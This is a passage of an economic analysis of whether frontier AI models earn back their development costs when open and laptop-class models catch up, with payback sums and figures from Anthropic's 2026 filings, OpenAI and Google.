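Laptop-class models cost much less to train than flagship models. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Qwen4-Max has 71 billion active parameters and Qwen4-35B-A3B has between 3 and 4 billion, so training the small model on the same text would take roughly a twentieth as much computing. A company can afford to give away a small model to gain publicity or cloud customers, even if it can no longer afford to do so with its flagship.

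Alibaba also loses few sales by releasing the small model, because a customer who needs Qwen4-Max for long coding jobs won't be satisfied with a model that fits on a laptop. Google and OpenAI have made the same choice, releasing Gemma and gpt-oss openly while keeping their Gemini and GPT models closed. Small models also worry governments less, because they are further behind the frontier.

A company that stops releasing the weights of its flagship model can still use that model as a teacher for its small ones. Independent developers would be worse off, since on-policy distillation normally requires the teacher's weights. They would have to rely on older open models or on answers bought from closed ones. Fewer companies would then be able to make good laptop models, and most of them would also sell closed models. They might stop improving their free models once those began to compete with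 the paid ones.

Weak demand is less likely to stop companies from releasing open models. Lambert describes personal agents that run on people's own machines as a large and mostly ignored market for these models. He expects American developers to start regaining ground in open-model adoption in early 2027, partly because of smaller models such as Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron.

If companies stopped releasing flagship open models but kept releasing small ones, the frontier labs would face price pressure later and on fewer tasks. Laptop models trail closed ones by two or three times as long as the best open models do, so a lab could charge extra for a new ability on short questions for two or three times as long. On long coding jobs, which laptop models often fail to finish, it might be able to do so for much longer.

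## Whether frontier models earn back what they cost

A frontier lab spends billions of dollars developing a model and has only a few months to earn the money back before competitors offer something similar for less. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell about $3 billion short of doing so in 2025. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 look better, and it may be earning back the cost of developing its models in two to four months. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing, and it will owe much of that even if prices fall.

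### A payback sum

Suppose a model costs T to develop and earns a gross profit of G a month. An open model matches it after L months. From then on the lab keeps only a fraction r of its monthly profit, until it replaces the model in month N. The model pays for itself if

G × L + r × G × (N − L) > T

A model that costs $6 billion, earns $1 billion a month and stays on sale for 12 months would bring in $12 billion with no open competitor, a gain of $6 billion. The table shows the gain or loss, in billions of dollars, if an open model arrives.

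| Open model matches it after | Lab keeps none of its profit | Lab keeps a quarter | Lab keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | −4.0 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| 3 months | −3.0 | −0.75 | +1.5 |
| 4 months | −2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 6 months | 0 | +1.5 | +3.0 |

The lab has to keep a quarter of its profit to break even if the lag is four months, about the recent average, and a third if it is three months.

Each extra month of lead is worth G × (1 − r), or $750 million if the lab keeps a quarter of its profit. That is the most it should pay, per model, to delay copying by a month. Enforcing its terms can also cost a lab revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion, though many of those customers may have had nothing to do with copying.

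The fraction r can fall quickly, because a price cut comes entirely out of profit. If a lab charges $10 for tokens that cost it $4 to produce, its profit is $6. Cutting the price to $7 halves the profit, and cutting it to $5.50 leaves a quarter, even if every customer stays. Losing three quarters of its customers at the original price would also leave the lab with a quarter of its profit.

### What a laptop model changes

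A laptop-class model that matches the lab's model in month 14 doesn't change the calculation, because the lab stopped selling its model as its best in month 12. A laptop model that arrives earlier does little extra damage, because a large hosted model has usually arrived first. Suppose a hosted model arrives in month 4 and leaves the lab a quarter of its profit, and a laptop model arrives in month 8 and takes another tenth of the original profit for the last four months. The hosted model then costs the lab $6 billion and the laptop model $400 million.

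Labs also replace their best models much more often than once a year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for about four months. Laptop-class models trail closed ones by six months or more, so they arrive after a flagship has made most of its money.

Laptop models and small hosted ones compete more directly with a lab's cheap and older models, such as GPT-6 Luna. The research company FutureSearch concludes that OpenAI's average margin rose through 2025 because customers moved to cheaper older models and enterprise deals, while the margin on its newest models did not improve. If that is still true, laptop and small hosted models threaten some of OpenAI's highest-margin tokens, though Luna's low price leaves little profit on each token.

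A free user who switches to a model on their own laptop can even save the lab money. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent 40 to 50% of its inference computing in 2025 on free users. OpenAI has since begun showing advertisements to some of them, which the researchers think could bring in between $2 billion and $15 billion a year. As its advertising revenue grows, OpenAI loses more when a free user leaves.

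### What the sum leaves out

Demand for AI has been growing fast, but the calculation holds it constant. Suppose instead that, without an open model, the lab's profit would start at $1 billion a month and grow 10% each month, which is slower than Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026. If the open model arrives after four months and the lab keeps a quarter of its profit from then on, the frontier model earns $8.8 billion over the year, which is $2.8 billion more than it cost. With constant demand, it only broke even. But the open model also takes away more profit than it did with constant demand, because 78% of the $21.4 billion the lab would have earned without it comes after the fourth month.

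All the research is also counted as a cost of one model in this calculation, although much of it carries over to the next. If half of the $6 billion paid for methods the lab will use again, this model has to earn back only $3 billion, which it does in three months, even if it makes no profit after that.

Some of a model's value never appears as revenue, because a lab can also use the model to speed up its next research project. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, describes Anthropic's core plan as using its models to build their successors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it may soon meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up its progress.

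Other omissions make the sum too favorable to the lab. Older open models already limit the lab's prices during the first L months, so a shorter lag reduces G as well as L. Other closed labs can also take the customers before open models do, and the lab has to pay for the money it spends on development. Broadcom is lending Anthropic money for chips at 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Borrowing $6 billion for a year at that rate would cost $540 million, enough to turn break-even into a loss.

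### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Sevilla and colleagues tried to answer the question for GPT-5. Companies don't publish revenue by model, so the team counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They estimate revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration took up nearly all of that, before counting the roughly 20% of revenue OpenAI owed Microsoft under their agreement.

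Sevilla and colleagues take GPT-5's development cost to be what OpenAI spent on research in the four months before its launch, about $5 billion. GPT-5 earned about $500 million a month in gross profit, so it needed ten months to cover that cost but had only four. Their 90% range for the gross margin is 25% to 45%, and even 45% would give only $2.7 billion over the four months.

GPT-5 had little time to earn back its cost because of competition from other labs, not from open models, according to one analysis. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base version of GPT-5 within three months. If closed competitors replace each other every few months, a model can fail to pay for itself before an open one catches up.

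The development cost is the least certain number in the estimate because there is no clear way to divide the roughly $15 billion OpenAI spent on research in 2025 among its models. Including the work on earlier reasoning models would worsen the result, but charging some of the $5 billion to GPT-5's successors would improve it. OpenAI also kept many of the subscribers it gained during those four months. The researchers raised their estimate of inference costs in March 2026 after hearing from people familiar with the matter. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

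The labs' chief executives argue that each model makes money even though the company doesn't. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* reproduces a simplified example from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, while spending $1 billion on the next one. The second model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on a third. The first two models each earn twice what they cost to train, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

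In this example, the lab's total profit depends mostly on its newest model, the third. If that model also earns double its cost, or $20 billion, and the lab then stops training, the lab finishes $11.1 billion ahead. If open models take half of that $20 billion, it finishes $1.1 billion ahead. If they take three quarters, it loses $3.9 billion in total, even though both earlier models were profitable. The example leaves out the cost of serving customers, so a real lab would have less room for error.

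### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic filed its third-quarter results with US regulators on 2 November, in an amendment to its plan to list its shares. The table gives the main 2026 figures in billions of dollars. The first-quarter operating result and computing cost are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
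| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Anthropic attributed its return to a loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. With stock-based pay also excluded, its adjusted margin was 15%, according to Nolan, down from 19% in the second quarter but above the 11% it had told investors to expect.

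It is harder to say how much Anthropic spent on serving customers and how much on research. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of the tokens Anthropic served in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion and its computing costs for research at $9.7 billion. The $9.7 billion can't all be computing costs, because it is more than the total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It may be the whole research budget, including staff.

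If so, it allows a rough estimate of the payback time. Anthropic's research in the first half of the year mostly went into models it sold later, so third-quarter sales are a fair comparison. Even if all the third-quarter computing went to serving customers, Anthropic would have $7.1 billion left, or $2.4 billion a month, and earn back $9.7 billion in about four months. If serving instead took 15% of revenue, as Herrera and Kahn's first-half figures imply, Anthropic would earn it back in about two months.

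The truth is probably between those estimates. A serving cost of 15% would mean a gross margin of 85%, but Anthropic had projected about 40% as recently as December 2025, so the $2.4 billion may leave out some costs. The slower estimate is still far better than GPT-5's ten months, but it is about equal to the average lag of open models, so Anthropic would make little profit if a strong open model took most of its business as soon as it was released.

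Each new model also has to earn back a higher cost than the last. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and now spends close to $40 billion a year. If research takes a constant share of that spending, the profit from each model has to quadruple every year just to keep the payback time the same.

### What the filing says about prices

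Anthropic tells investors that price cuts on new models and contract discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the cause. The $600 million is small next to the $5.4 billion increase in revenue, so price cuts explain little of the slowdown.

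Mowshowitz offers other reasons for the slower growth. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable had problems over how long Anthropic retained customers' data, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. People may also use AI less in the summer. All of these fit competition between closed labs better than competition from open models. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Sacra's estimate of annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

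Existing customers have been spending much more, which would be surprising if many were switching away. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. But it also warns in the prospectus that it may have to reduce token prices. About 79% of its revenue comes from usage-based sales, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

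Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. The contracted revenue it has yet to earn rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. These customers must still pay the minimum if they move their work to an open model, so Anthropic gets a higher r in later months in exchange for the discount.

### Commitments of $895 billion

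Anthropic has to commit more to its suppliers than its customers commit to it. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of the long contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

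Anthropic may not have to pay about a quarter of the total, or $213.8 billion. It can cancel some of the contracts that make up this sum, and the rest depend on conditions that Anthropic or its suppliers have yet to meet. But it expects to pay another $150 to $175 billion under arrangements that have no fixed dollar amount.

The first $69.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments is due in the 12 months to September 2027. If its revenue stayed at October's annual rate of about $80 billion, Anthropic would have about $10 billion left for staff and everything else. If prices fell 10% and use didn't grow, it would have about $2 billion left. The commitments then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To earn $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spends on computing, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion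 a year, two and a half times October's rate.

It can afford to miss that target for a while. At the end of September, it had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, because many of its largest expenses, such as stock-based pay, don't use cash.

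Anthropic accepts these long commitments partly because short-term computing, on which it spent $5.0 billion, is expensive. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners build and manage data centres and Anthropic leases the equipment. Rent over the five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion before interest, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of the financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

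Some of this financing makes Anthropic depend more on its own success. Interest on the Broadcom notes is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If open models pushed prices down, Anthropic might miss those targets and lose access to money when it needed more.

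### Why prepaid computing makes price falls hurt

When the hypothetical lab with $100 of revenue lost a fifth of its business to open models, its serving cost fell from $40 to $32 and its loss rose from $10 to $22. If the lab had already bought the computing on take-or-pay terms, its serving cost would have stayed at $40 and its loss would have risen to $30, the same as if it had cut prices by a fifth and kept every customer.

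A lab with prepaid capacity therefore has a strong reason to cut prices. Once it has committed to paying for a chip, serving one more request costs it almost nothing, so almost any price is better than leaving the chip idle. If several labs have spare capacity at once, each gains by undercutting the others, and prices can fall below the full cost of serving even without competition from open models. Open models make this more likely because they give customers another option.

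Data centres have the same problem, since most of their costs come up front. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, so switching off the whole site would save only about a tenth of its total yearly cost.

A lab can run more experiments on its idle chips, whereas an airline has no similar use for empty seats. If the $8 of unused serving capacity in the example replaced computing that the lab would otherwise have bought for research, its loss would return to $22. This works only while the lab has research worth running and can still afford the researchers.

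### Selling spare capacity

A company with too many chips can also rent them to another company. Elon Musk's xAI built the Colossus data centres to train its Grok models, and its competitor Anthropic now uses them. Anthropic pays SpaceX, xAI's owner, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to InterCapital. Later deals raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in the newsletter AI: Reset to Zero, attributes to the AI business.

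SpaceX found a buyer because computing was scarce and Anthropic was willing to pay extra for it. Suppose a lab has $1 billion of capacity it no longer needs. If it can rent the capacity out for 70% of what it pays, it loses $300 million instead of the full billion. But if cheap open models reduced every lab's need for chips at once, the labs would all try to rent out capacity, and the rent might fall to 20% of what they pay. Renting out capacity protects a lab well when it loses customers to a competitor that then needs more chips, but much less when total demand falls.

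The $1.25 billion contract also lets either side leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could drop the capacity if prices fell, and SpaceX could take it back if it wanted the chips for Grok or could get a higher price.

Lenders already distinguish between data-centre companies by who their customers are. Patience reports that Lambda, which rents out chips, borrowed $1 billion in October with an investment-grade credit rating. In the same month, the Australian company Firmus, which had $51 million of annual revenue, gave up its plan to list at a value of more than $30 billion. Patience thinks the difference is whether a creditworthy customer has signed a contract. If a frontier lab's own credit weakened, the companies that built data centres for it would also find it harder to borrow.

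Interest rates can do this even if open models don't. Shares in CoreWeave, another company that rents out chips, fell 15.5% on 14 October after bad inflation figures, and the yield on some of its bonds passed 15%. In August, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. The October fall suggests that this conclusion depends on credit markets remaining stable.

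### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI hasn't published accounts as detailed as Anthropic's, and its listing is now likely in 2027, according to Parekh. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion in earlier reports. The lower figure is still about two and a half times the rate at the end of 2025. Patience warns that the labs calculate annualized revenue differently, so a comparison with Anthropic's $80 billion is only rough.

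OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion, so the new money would cover nearly six years of losses at that rate. But its spending on computing has been tripling every year, and its losses will grow too unless revenue keeps up. OpenAI also has more to lose than Anthropic from models that run on laptops, because it depends more on consumers.

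Google doesn't need each Gemini model to pay for itself on schedule. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns large profits from advertising and can put Gemini into products that already have billions of users, such as Search and Android. Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres, which can make its tokens cheaper to produce. If open models drove the price of AI towards cost, Google could accept thin margins on Gemini for years, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep persuading investors to fund them.

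Google also earns money from its competitors. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, and Google owns part of Anthropic, so if a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google can still collect part of the revenue. Google depends more on the industry's total demand for computing than on the success of any one model.

Even the richest companies are reaching the limit of what they can pay for out of income. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. This doesn't show that Alphabet itself had passed the limit. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings, and its shareholders may ask harder questions about AI that earns thin margins.

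### Whether local models reduce demand for data centres

Laptop models mostly take over small requests, which made up only 8% of spending in the earlier example of 90 questions and 10 coding tasks. If computing use splits about the same way, moving every question to a laptop would reduce the need for data centres by about 8%. Customers would have to run only about 9% more coding tasks to offset that.

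Local models can also create work for data centres, because developers train them there, often with a large teacher model running alongside. People who get used to a free agent on a laptop may also send its hardest steps to a paid model, as Lambert expects. Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Since DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, open models have improved greatly and the labs' spending on computing has kept multiplying, but rapid growth in the use of AI could explain both.

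Efficient hosted models could reduce the need for chips far more. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 and 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones. Customers who switched would have to run more than ten times as many agents to keep the same chips busy. Some of that growth is likely, because agents that cost a tenth as much are worth using for many more jobs. But a data centre that a lab planned around frontier prices would then earn much less per chip.

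Laptops and data centres also compete for memory. High-bandwidth memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, and the few manufacturers that make it also make the memory in laptops. A model on one person's laptop sits idle most of the day, so moving requests from shared servers to laptops would take more memory in total. If enough people bought 64 GB machines to run their own models, memory would become more expensive for data centres as well.
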